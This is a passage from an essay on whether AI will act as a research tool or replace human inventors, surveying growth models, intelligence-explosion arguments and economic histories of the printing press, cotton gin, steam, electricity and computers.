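The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. Someone who knows 10 ideas can form about a thousand combinations, and someone who knows 20 can form about a million. Almost all of them are useless, so the hard part is finding the few that are valuable. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a growth model around this problem. Leaving out a constant, each researcher's output in the model is

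new ideas = (Z^θ − 1) / θ

Here Z is the number of possible combinations of the ideas the researcher can draw on, and θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers can find the valuable ones. As θ approaches zero, the expression approaches the logarithm of Z, so a researcher who knows twice as much discovers twice as much. If θ is 0.1, someone with 20 ideas produces 30 units of new ideas and someone with 40 produces 150, five times as many.

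In this model, AI helps researchers get more out of existing knowledge in two ways. Search engines that find relevant papers increase the number of ideas a researcher can use, and programs that predict which molecules or genetic changes are worth testing raise θ.

The effect of a higher θ on long-run growth depends on what happens to θ as knowledge accumulates. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the search eventually becomes too complex for any tool, so θ falls back to zero. AI then speeds up growth for a time, after which growth returns to its old rate. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. They preferred the first assumption partly because no reasonable growth model can handle unlimited acceleration. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether AI's effect will fade, because the fading is one of its assumptions.

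The model also relies on an optimistic assumption about how fast ideas get harder to find. As the world's knowledge grows, each researcher is assumed to be able to use more of it in total, though a smaller share. This implies a long-run β below 1, whereas the historical estimate for the United States is about 3 if λ is 1. The two are compatible only if λ is below about a third, which would mean that adding researchers helps much less than economists usually assume.

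In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) ask which combinations of ideas firms will try once they have AI. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often but leads to bigger advances when it works. Their model assumes that AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones. One would expect firms to try more distant combinations as a result.

Competition can discourage firms from using AI to pursue radical inventions. A successful firm has a monopoly until somebody invents something better, and AI helps its rivals do that sooner. A radical invention also opens up new opportunities, which attract more rivals. The reward for a risky project may therefore not last as long as it used to. Under some conditions, firms first use AI to attempt more radical inventions, but turn to incremental ones once AI does more than a certain share of research tasks.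 Growth may still rise, because smaller inventions arrive more often, or it may rise and then fall.

Research on how scientists use AI has similarly mixed results. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and others in which natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. More productive scientists may also be more likely to adopt AI, so AI may not account for the whole difference in output. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew basic research towards proteins whose structures had been unknown. A tool can evidently steer researchers towards familiar or unfamiliar problems, depending on which work it makes easier.

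### What the models leave to people

People remain necessary in both models because of how the equations are written. Agrawal and colleagues multiply each researcher's output by a term for the number of researchers, so without researchers there are no discoveries, however good the AI is. Long-run growth in their model depends on population growth, as it does in Jones's.

Bazzichi and colleagues divide research into tasks. AI does a share α (alpha) of them and people do the rest. Apart from a constant, the effort that goes into a research project is

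(m × X)^α × L^(1−α)

where X is the amount of AI, m is its productivity and L is the number of researchers. If AI does half the tasks and the number of researchers stays the same, ten times as much AI raises research effort about 3.2 times. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the same increase raises it about 7.9 times. People are still essential at 90%, since effort is zero without them, but they limit research much less. If α reached 1, L would drop out of the equation altogether. The model excludes this case by assumption, so it can't be used as evidence that the case will never arise.

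The equations do not specify which tasks belong to people, but drug research suggests that one is deciding which of AI's suggestions to ignore. According to studies that Bazzichi and colleagues cite, AI speeds up drug discovery most at firms with deep knowledge of the field, because their experts can recognise its false leads. This skill becomes more valuable when a program can suggest thousands of candidates.

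### Invention has never depended on thinking alone

The research-tool view also has support from economic history. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has argued that modern growth came from a change in how Europeans produced and shared useful knowledge, which includes both how nature works and how to make things. Earlier societies had many inventors, but when nobody understood why a technique worked, people found it hard to improve, and progress tended to stop. From the seventeenth century, scientific societies, journals, encyclopedias and a wide network of letter writers made it easier to find out what others knew. Scholars also won reputations by publishing their findings, which gave them a reason not to keep secrets.

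Mokyr therefore counts some ways of organising research among the great methods of invention, and Cockburn and colleagues cite his example of the university. In 2021 Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and treated the Industrial Revolution as a new method of invention. On this view, the steam engine and the spinning machines were products of a new way of inventing, as each local variety of corn was a product of hybridisation.

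This may be the best historical argument for the research-tool view. If Crafts is right, a new method of invention helped bring about modern economic growth while people still did all the inventing. AI could then matter enormously to growth without replacing anyone.

This view also suggests where the limits might be. If AI makes ideas easier to produce, researchers still need ways to test them, share the results and decide whom to believe. Cockburn and colleagues thought that progress with deep learning would depend heavily on who could get access to data. A company that keeps its data private gains an advantage over its rivals but prevents other researchers from combining that data with their own. The model by Agrawal and colleagues includes a similar effect. When θ is above zero, two teams that merge discover more than they would separately, so AI is more useful where researchers can easily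 work together.

Invention has always needed institutions, but that doesn't mean it will always need people to do the research. AI systems could read the journals, use the shared data and check each other's results. Some institutions also exist mainly because researchers are human. Baily and colleagues list parts of a scientist's job outside research projects, including training students, recruiting collaborators and winning support for a programme. An artificial researcher that a laboratory can copy doesn't need a doctoral supervisor. It would still need money, equipment and often legal permission, which are more likely to be lasting limits.

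### When a tool is no longer only a tool

People who hold the break view can accept nearly all of this history. They reply that scientists using a microscope still had to choose what to look at and decide whether the result was interesting. An AI system that chooses the problem, designs the experiment and judges the result is doing the part of research that earlier tools left to people. In the DNA example, such a system would find the double helix and also notice what the structure meant for heredity.

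Baily and colleagues discussed early systems of this type, called research agents, which try to carry out a whole project from the question to the written paper. They described such agents as several methods of invention in one. They also doubted whether AI trained mostly on text could discover the basic laws behind what it observes rather than just learn many rules of thumb, and researchers disagreed about this. Whatever the answer, calling AI a method of invention does not settle whether it will be a better microscope or a replacement for the biologist. The category includes both, because a machine that did all of a scientist's work would certainly make research cheaper.

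The word "direct" is ambiguous in a similar way. A health minister directs medical research by deciding which diseases get money, but does not invent the drugs. People could keep this kind of authority over AI even if they no longer did any of the research. The important question for economic growth is how much human work each discovery requires.

Suppose that a discovery now takes 1,000 hours of human work and AI reduces this to 10. The same number of people could then direct 100 times as much research. After that, research could grow only as fast as the number of people directing it, unless the hours per discovery kept falling. The research-tool view would still be correct in this case. If a discovery needed no human hours at all, the number of people would no longer limit research, even if people still owned every laboratory and decided which diseases to cure.

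## The view that human-level AI would replace the inventor

The view that AI would replace the inventor goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

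Good therefore concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge quotes both the claim and the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

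Good's machine is far more capable than human-level AI, which only has to match people. His argument still applies fairly well to human-level AI, because a company with one artificial engineer could run thousands of copies of it.

### The missing premise

By definition, an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines. That doesn't mean it can design a machine better than itself, and even if it can, the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a second that is 10% better, the second designs a third that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good said, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

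The conclusion therefore needs a further premise: as machines improve, their ability to make the next improvement has to keep up with its difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence. A simple equation makes the premise precise:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

S is the machine's ability as an inventor, which we set to 1 at the start, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. β again measures how fast improvement gets harder. If β is negative, improvement gets easier.

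| β | S at t = 1 | S at t = 2 | Time for each doubling of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | infinite | 29% shorter than the last |
| 0 | 2.72 | 7.39 | always the same |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 41% longer than the last |

With β at −0.5, each doubling of S takes so much less time than the last that S becomes infinite after two units of time. With β at 0, S grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. With β at 0.5, the machine keeps improving forever, but its growth rate keeps falling. A unit of time could be a month or a decade, so the equation can't be used to predict when any of this would happen.

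In practice, the infinite value means growth would keep speeding up until something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy, slowed it down.

AI could be Good's "last invention", replacing human inventors, without causing an explosion or making growth accelerate. Even with β at 0.5, the machine is 36 times as capable at t = 10 as at the start, and people would have had little to add for most of that time.

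β in this equation isn't quite the β of the idea production function, because here the researcher improves along with the technology. If a machine that is twice as good does twice as much research, difficulty also has to double before the growth rate stops rising. With λ at 1, a β of 0 in Good's case therefore corresponds to a β of 1 in the idea production function, and the historical value of about 3 corresponds to 2. From here on, β again means the one in the idea production function.

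### How output could turn into research

Economists extend Good's argument to include the rest of the economy, which has to pay for the machines. People in rich countries don't have more children as they get richer, so higher output no longer produces more researchers. Higher output would feed back into invention again if it were spent on machines that do research.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI might differ from electricity or computers because it could substitute for labour. Labour is a main driver of growth, and it is the only input of that importance that an economy can't increase by reinvesting its output. Earlier technologies made workers more productive but couldn't make more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu wouldn't expect even cheap nuclear fusion to have the same effect as AI, because it couldn't do so either. Jones (2026), in *A.I.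 and Our Economic Future*, also allows that automating intelligence may have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors had.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model how output feeds back into research. They treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. In their model, research consists of many tasks, and machines do some while people do the rest. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily more of one makes up for less of another) is below 1, so every task is essential.

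Suppose machines take over half of the research tasks and become so plentiful that those tasks no longer limit research. The same researchers can then concentrate on the other half. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort quadruples. After that, more machines add nothing, and effort again grows only as fast as the number of researchers. With β at 3 and λ at 1, technology ends up about 59% more advanced than it would have been (a factor of the cube root of 4), and growth returns to its old rate. This is roughly the research-tool view in mathematical form.

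Continuous automation can do more. Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, leaving researchers to concentrate on fewer and fewer. With the same elasticity, research effort grows by 2% a year even with a constant number of researchers. If β were 0.5, ideas would grow by a steady 4% a year. But this requires machines to stay plentiful, and with a constant population and β above 1, output would grow too slowly to supply enough of them.

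Once machines can do every research task, the number of researchers drops out of the equation. With λ at 1 it becomes

growth rate of ideas = K × A^(−β)

where K is the number of machines. People still produce the goods in this version, so a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which in time pays for about 1% more machines and so 1% more research. Meanwhile, the next improvement has become β% harder. If β is below 1, effort grows faster than difficulty, and each improvement speeds up the next. Aghion and colleagues prove that incomes in the model then become infinite in a finite time. If β is about 3, difficulty grows faster than effort, and the loop runs down.

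In this model, then, growth can explode only once machines have taken over the last few tasks. But Aghion and colleagues show that if the elasticity is exactly 1, growth can explode while people still do some of the tasks, as long as machines do enough of the others.

### Machines that build machines

Automating production could also change how growth works, because machines could then build more machines. Suppose the machines in a fully automated economy produce output worth half their own value each year. The economy invests a fifth of that output in new machines, and 5% of the old ones wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 5% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 15% a year, and after another doubling, by 35%.

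Growth in this example keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. The example doesn't require AI to do research, because human scientists working at their usual pace could supply the better technology.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models in which AI automates production and models in which it automates research. They found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Workers' share of total income would fall towards zero, although wages might rise or fall. Automating research by itself might not produce such a change.

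A common objection is that natural resources would stop this kind of growth. Trammell and Korinek reply that resources such as land and minerals earn less than 5% of income, and that this share isn't noticeably rising. If the share stays fixed, growth settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating forever. That rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines and other capital. Capital now earns about a third of income, so technology that improves by 1% a year gives output growth of about 1.5% a year. If capital earned 95%, the same improvement in technology would give output growth of 20% a year.

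The economy could also reach full automation without a sudden advance in AI. Suppose a robot could do any job but cost far more than a worker. As ordinary growth raised wages, the robot would eventually become the cheaper option, even if its price never fell. The steady growth that the continuity view predicts would then bring about the break. It is still an assumption that such a robot can be built at any price.

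Automating research alone would have a much weaker effect on growth. Trammell and Korinek use the historical ratio of λ to β, about one third. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating every research job in the world would raise long-run growth in technology from 0.33% to 0.5%. With a constant population, growth would eventually die out.

But the long run could be far off. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, which is estimated to perform 10^15 computations a second, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the total capacity of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. Research could therefore speed up greatly before a shortage of people to build the chips slowed it. Trammell and Korinek think the artificial researchers might find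 ways to automate everything else during this period, which would make the faster growth permanent.

The burst might be smaller for several reasons. Some experiments may have to run one after another, however many researchers there are. Researchers may also need data that only the wider economy can produce. Competition may discourage investment, as in the model by Bazzichi and colleagues. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

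The two kinds of automation have a much larger effect together. If machines earn 95% of income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output, and with it the number of machines, by about 20%. If those machines also do the research, research effort rises by about 20%, while a β of 3 makes the next improvement only 3% harder. That β would stop the loop if people still had to produce the goods, but here it is far too small. Trammell and Korinek add that resources might eventually become a tighter limit, but they expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first.

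### Whether research would be the main route

People who accept the break view disagree about which kind of automation matters more. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research has contributed too little to past growth for automating it to be the main way AI speeds up growth. They expect AI to eventually do nearly all valuable work better than people, and they think growth could become ten times faster or more, but they expect most of the increase to come from automating ordinary jobs.

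Erdil and Barnett start from official US estimates for 1988 to 2022, when output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. Research by private firms accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this. They attribute another 0.2 points to public research, so private and public research together account for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more capital, and the rest from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

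Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is much more to gain from automating labour in general. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises US output by about 0.6%, and that 1% more research raises it by about a fifth as much. If these ratios held for very large changes, a hundred times as much labour would multiply output by 16, and a hundred times as much research would multiply it by less than 2. The multiple for research would be about 4 using estimates from Bloom and colleagues, which Erdil and Barnett think overstate the effect of research.

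The one-fifth figure depends on how economists treat capital. Jones attributes about half of US growth to new ideas and doesn't count capital's contribution separately, since firms install more machines largely because better technology makes them worth buying. Erdil and Barnett attribute the growth from those machines to investment. Both methods are legitimate, but Jones's is better suited to asking what growth would have been without new ideas. Research therefore probably contributes more than a fifth, though this doesn't affect the point about the much larger amount of ordinary labour.

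Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI won't be able to automate researchers before most other workers. They took 14 tasks from an official description of a medical scientist's job and judged that an AI with only abstract reasoning could do six of them, including just one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. They think an AI able to do all of this could already do most ordinary jobs, so broad automation would come first.

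That argument is good for medicine but weaker for AI research, which takes place mostly on computers. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons, besides the lack of regulation, why AI companies might automate their own research early. Their researchers are expensive, and the companies have years of their own code to train on. Mistakes also do less harm than they would in surgery, because a research team can discard nine bad ideas and keep the tenth.

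Erdil and Barnett accept that AI might improve its own software in a loop, but they think a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably stop it early. According to the reply, they don't discuss a second loop, in which AI designs better chips and the chips run more AI. But this loop needs factories to make the chips, so the faster it runs, the more it depends on automating work outside research. AI research could easily be the first field to speed up without producing most of the growth.

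### How likely explosive growth would be

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as world output rising within a year to at least 30% above its previous peak. That is roughly ten times today's growth rate, and the definition doesn't require the rate to keep rising. At 30% a year the world economy would double in under three years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%.

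One of their arguments for it doesn't depend on any new inventions after human-level AI. An economy that invests a fifth of its income could grow 30% a year just by adding artificial workers, if each one cost no more than about $15,000 to set up. They estimate that enough computing power to match one human brain cost roughly that much in 2023. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because matching a brain might take ten times as much computing, and they leave out the cost of robots. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years.

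They then considered nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth if AI could do nearly all human work. On their scale, "unlikely" means a 10% to 33% chance, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent it. Governments could limit the training of large models or forbid the use of AI in hospitals and courts. But better software and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of building AI, so enforcing the rules would require more and more surveillance, and a country that relaxed them could gain enormous wealth and military power. Erdil and Besiroglu note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers got around both bans. This precedent is weaker than they suggest, because England was trying to keep machines from foreigners, while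 the objection is that governments will restrict AI at home. Nuclear power, which they mention and set aside, seems a closer comparison, and regulation did make a large difference there.

They also think inputs such as land, energy and factories are unlikely to grow too slowly to allow explosive growth. From the past record of accelerating growth, they estimate a roughly 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth becomes ten times faster, but they lower this after looking at particular inputs. By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. For factories, their best precedent is China, whose economy has grown by 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require twice that best rate across the whole world, and that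 is a lot to infer from one country that was copying technology from richer ones.

They think absolute physical limits, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy a computation needs, are very unlikely to matter. They calculate that physics would allow enough computing on Earth to run 10^17 artificial workers, more than ten million for every person alive. This is convincing for growth this century, which is all the objection concerns.

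They judge three other objections unlikely to succeed: that automation will be slow, that companies won't be able to make AI reliable enough to use, and that official statistics will miss the growth. They consider it very unlikely that research will prove too hard, that people's preference for human-made goods and services will hold growth back, or that AI will have no more effect on growth than earlier technologies had.

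If human-level AI arrives this century, Besiroglu and Erdil put the chance of explosive growth by the century's end at about even. They seem to have become more confident since then. The listing for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview with them, describes them as convinced that explosive growth will come, though they don't find an intelligence explosion plausible. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a financial interest in the answer.

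The even chance also depends on how the nine objections combine. If they were independent and each had a probability in the middle of its range, the chance that none succeeded would be only about a quarter. Erdil and Besiroglu get a higher figure because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. They think most of the objections depend on how much a very large number of capable minds can achieve by working in parallel. If those minds can achieve a great deal, they will find ways around most of the bottlenecks; otherwise, several of the objections could be right at once.

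## What the printing press, the cotton gin and later inventions did to growth

One of the nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu considered was that AI would affect growth no more than earlier technologies did. That would limit AI to an effect that was often smaller than those technologies' fame suggests. Economists find no effect of the printing press on national income, and steam added almost nothing to British growth for 60 years after James Watt patented his engine.

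### The printing press

Before 1450, one man needed a year to copy a Bible, according to *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of university lecture slides. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press in Mainz around 1450. The press took over the copying, but people still wrote, translated, edited and typeset the books. By 1500, printers had opened presses in about 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds.

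The printing press had little visible effect on national figures, partly because the book trade was tiny. If households spent 0.1% of their income on books, a two-thirds fall in price would save them about 0.07% of income on the books they already bought. This leaves out what people did with the additional books, which historians think mattered far more.

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, used city growth to look for the printing press's wider benefits. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, usually with better wages or opportunities. He found that cities with a press before 1500 had a 60% higher growth rate over the next century than otherwise similar cities. In one of his estimates, a city with an early press had about a fifth more people in 1600 than a similar city without one.

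Printers preferred big cities, which makes the press's effect on growth harder to measure. Of the cities with population figures, the 30% that had an early press contained 58% of the urban population. Dittmar therefore controlled for each city's size and for advantages such as a university, a port or a navigable river. He also found that the printing cities had grown no faster than the others in the century before 1500, so printers had not simply gone to places that were already growing faster.

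Printers might still have gone to cities that they expected to boom. To deal with this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where at first only a few men knew how the technology worked. Of two similar cities, one 100 km from Mainz and the other 800 km, the nearer was more likely to get an early press, for a reason unrelated to its prospects. Dittmar found that being near Mainz went with faster growth after printing arrived but not before, which makes the press the likely cause. The estimated effect was again very large.

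The method works only if distance from Mainz affected growth through printing alone. The Reformation makes this less certain, because it also began in Germany and may have encouraged growth by promoting literacy. Dittmar's results hold when he accounts for Protestantism, but printers helped spread Protestantism, so their effects are hard to separate completely.

Some cities could also grow faster without the whole country growing faster. A merchant who moved to a city because it had a press made that city larger and his old one smaller. Dittmar calculates that printing accounts for 18% of the growth of European cities between 1500 and 1600, assuming that the presses did not slow the growth of other cities. He has some evidence for this assumption, but most Europeans lived in the countryside, so even a real gain in the cities could be too small to notice in national income.

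The gains seem to have been mainly commercial. Ports with a press did best, and in other cities the advantage of having a press was small enough to be due to chance. New textbooks of commercial arithmetic taught merchants to convert currencies and calculate interest, and after 1494 they could also learn double-entry bookkeeping from print. These benefits stayed near the presses because books were heavy and damp ruined them. In the late 1500s, a journey of about 360 km added 20% to a book's price.

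Dittmar estimates that a city with an early printing press was about 21% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been, 30% larger by 1700 and 35% larger by 1800. Most of that gain came by 1600, so the press seems to have made cities larger over a century or two without permanently raising their growth rate.

There is a good argument in principle for calling the printing press a method of invention. Mokyr considers it one of the most important inventions for making existing knowledge easier to find, though he thinks its effect on the whole economy was small. Cheap books also gave researchers more ideas to combine, and in the model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, that leads to more discoveries.

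The evidence that print spread new techniques is weaker. Dittmar thinks it probably did little to spread industrial methods, which still travelled with skilled workers. Even the method of casting movable type remained largely a trade secret for almost a century, and the earliest known published instructions date from 1540. I would still count printing as a method of invention, but mainly for scholars, and neither city populations nor national income measures their discoveries.

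### The cotton gin

The cotton gin took over one task, separating the seeds from the fibre. Short-staple cotton, the kind that grew well inland in the American South, has sticky seeds, and a worker needed about a day to clean a pound by hand. Eli Whitney's gin, patented in 1794, pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. With it, one worker could clean about 50 pounds a day.

American cotton output rose almost at once after the cotton gin was introduced, from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to 73,000 in 1800 and 3.8 million in 1860. British mills already had spinning machines and were short of cotton, and planters could use a gin without reorganising the rest of their work. This is probably why the gin spread much faster than steam or electricity.

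The cotton still needed planting, weeding and picking, and planters forced enslaved people to do this work. The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860. The gin does not account for the whole increase. Most of the growth after 1808, when Congress's ban on importing enslaved people took effect, came from births. But cotton made slavery much more profitable at a time when some Americans expected it to decline. Slaveholders and traders moved about a million people from the older slave states to new cotton land further south and west, much of which the government had taken from Native Americans.

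Picking became the slowest step. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode estimate that the amount one person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, mainly because of better varieties of cotton. The historian Edward Baptist attributes the rise to violence against the pickers. Machines took over most of the picking only after the Second World War, about 150 years after the gin.

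Even in 1860, cotton was only around 5% of US national income, although it made up about half of exports. The gin had a very large effect on one crop but a modest one on the economy, and nobody used it to do research.

The cotton gin is also missing from a widely used list of 24 general-purpose technologies by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The list runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology and includes printing, the steam engine, electricity and the computer. It is broad enough to include the factory system, but the gin does not qualify because only one sector used it.

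The cotton gin is a useful warning that automating one task can increase demand for the tasks around it, and that the people who do those tasks may suffer as a result. It is a weaker guide than the other four cases to what AI will do to growth, because a gin could only clean cotton, while the same AI model can write a contract, translate it and check the software that stores it.

### Steam

Steam engines took over work that muscles, water wheels and windmills had done. They pumped water out of mines and turned machinery, and later drove trains and ships. People still designed and operated the machines and did everything that power alone could not do.

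Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much of the growth in British output per worker came from steam. He added the contribution of the steam equipment that each worker had to the contribution of improvements in that equipment. For engines in mines and factories, he measured the improvements by the fall in the cost of steam power. His results, in percentage points of growth a year, were:

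| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied only as much power as water, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to have its main effect. By then the Industrial Revolution, which people often attribute to steam, was largely over.

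Early steam engines burned too much coal. Those built before Watt used about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour, and Watt's used 12.5. High-pressure engines reduced this to about 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. The difference mattered most at sea, where coal took up cargo space. In 1870, steamships could make money on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, they could do so between Britain and California.

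Crafts's figures for the full 150 years add up to a gain of about 29% in output per worker from steam. This is a lot for one technology, but it comes to less than 0.2% a year. Even at its peak, steam contributed only 0.41 percentage points a year, while the British economy was growing by about 2.4% a year.

These figures could be too high or too low. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways, investors would have put their money into something else that paid about as well. His approach would count only improvements in the equipment, which would halve steam's estimated contribution after 1850. But Crafts left out indirect benefits. For example, better engines from the 1860s allowed larger factories, and cheap shipping let countries specialise in what they did best. Crafts thinks including such benefits would strengthen his conclusion that steam mattered most after 1850.

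Crafts also tested some economists' prediction, based on the theory of general-purpose technologies, that growth should slow when one technology is exhausted and the next is not ready. They had used this to explain a slowdown in late Victorian Britain, between steam and electricity. But Crafts found that any fall in steam's contribution to productivity growth was well under 0.1 percentage points a year, and that industry was still adding steam engines quickly.

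Steam power prompted few inventions in other industries at first. Inventors had designed all the main textile machines for other sources of power. The engine was not a research tool, but it gave physicists a problem to study. In the 1850s their theory of heat explained why high pressure saved coal, and engineers then put much more effort into high-pressure engines.

### Electricity

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. History News Network describes such a factory as many floors stacked around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. Electricity took over distributing power inside the factory, but people still operated the machines, and engineers had to work out how to design a factory without shafts.

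Manufacturers switched to electric motors in three stages, according to *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing*. They first used a large motor to turn the old shafts, then divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Eventually they gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labour and capital. Most of that gain required the later stages.

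New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s, but David notes that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in US factories. Horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* put the motors' share at about 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. Many factories at first generated their own electricity. Purchased electricity ran only about a third of factories' motor capacity in 1909, but almost two-thirds by 1929. The switch to electric motors therefore depended on power companies as well as factory owners.

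Productivity growth sped up in almost every branch of US manufacturing in the 1920s, when electric motors had become the main source of power. In 1990, David used this delay of about 40 years to argue that computers might also need decades to show results. US productivity growth rose about five years later.

Electricity's contribution to the surge in the 1920s is less clear. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares factories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds that the gains from electric power varied widely by country, with no general boost to productivity. This supports David and Wright's view that conditions in each country mattered too.

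In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas questioned whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They sorted 1920s patents held by publicly traded companies into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions. Patents have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so Moser and Nicholas counted how often inventors cited each one between 1976 and 2002, and from how many industries. Electrical patents were more original than the others when granted, but later patents cited them less often, from a narrower range of industries and over a shorter time. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not qualify as a general-purpose technology, and suggested that scientific advances in general had caused the surge of the 1920s.

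Kander, Enflo and Schön replied in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) that patent citations are the wrong test. Once everybody knows how to use an electric motor, nobody cites the patent for it, so the most widely used technologies may get few citations. The objection is reasonable, but basic chemistry also becomes common knowledge, so this would have to happen more often with electricity to explain the result. Kander and colleagues also pointed out that Moser and Nicholas had not measured productivity.

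Kander and colleagues used data from Swedish industry to study electricity's effect on energy use. A factory that switches from burning coal to buying electricity appears to save energy, but some of the energy loss has only moved to the power station. After correcting for this, they still found that electricity raised output per unit of energy in the machinery and chemical industries. That supports the view that electricity changed how factories worked, but it is not evidence about invention. Petralia (2018) describes the patent evidence on general-purpose technologies as inconclusive. A method for recombining DNA has passed a similar patent test, but a test that this method passes and electricity fails probably doesn't measure what economists mean by a general-purpose technology.

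Electricity affected research mostly through the companies that sold it. General Electric's laboratory, which Baily and colleagues count as a method of invention, grew out of the electrical industry. Scientists paid by the company did the inventing there.

### Computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living, often for astronomers or engineers. Machines took over that job completely, along with much of the work of storing, sorting and copying information. People still decided what to calculate and what to do with the answer.

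In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists call this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. David, who had earlier compared the computer with the dynamo, returned to the paradox in *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. The usual explanation is the delay that the productivity J-curve describes.

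Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, suggested instead that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon. He used estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for information and communications technology, which includes software and telephone equipment as well as computers. Between 1974 and 1990, this technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of US output per hour, which was half of the 1.36% total and more than steam contributed in any period. Computers were therefore in the productivity statistics when Solow made his remark, but growth from other sources was so weak that nobody noticed them.

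Growth in output per hour then rose from 1.54% a year in 1991–1995 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. The contribution of information technology doubled from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to explain the whole increase. A large part of that contribution came from the industry that made the equipment, which produced only about 2.5% of US output but added 0.77 points to growth by becoming more efficient.

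These figures imply that information technology raised US output per hour by about 30% in 28 years. Steam took 150 years to raise British output per worker by as much. The comparison overstates the difference a little, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality. Without that adjustment, the gain from information technology might be nearer 23%, which is still much faster than steam's.

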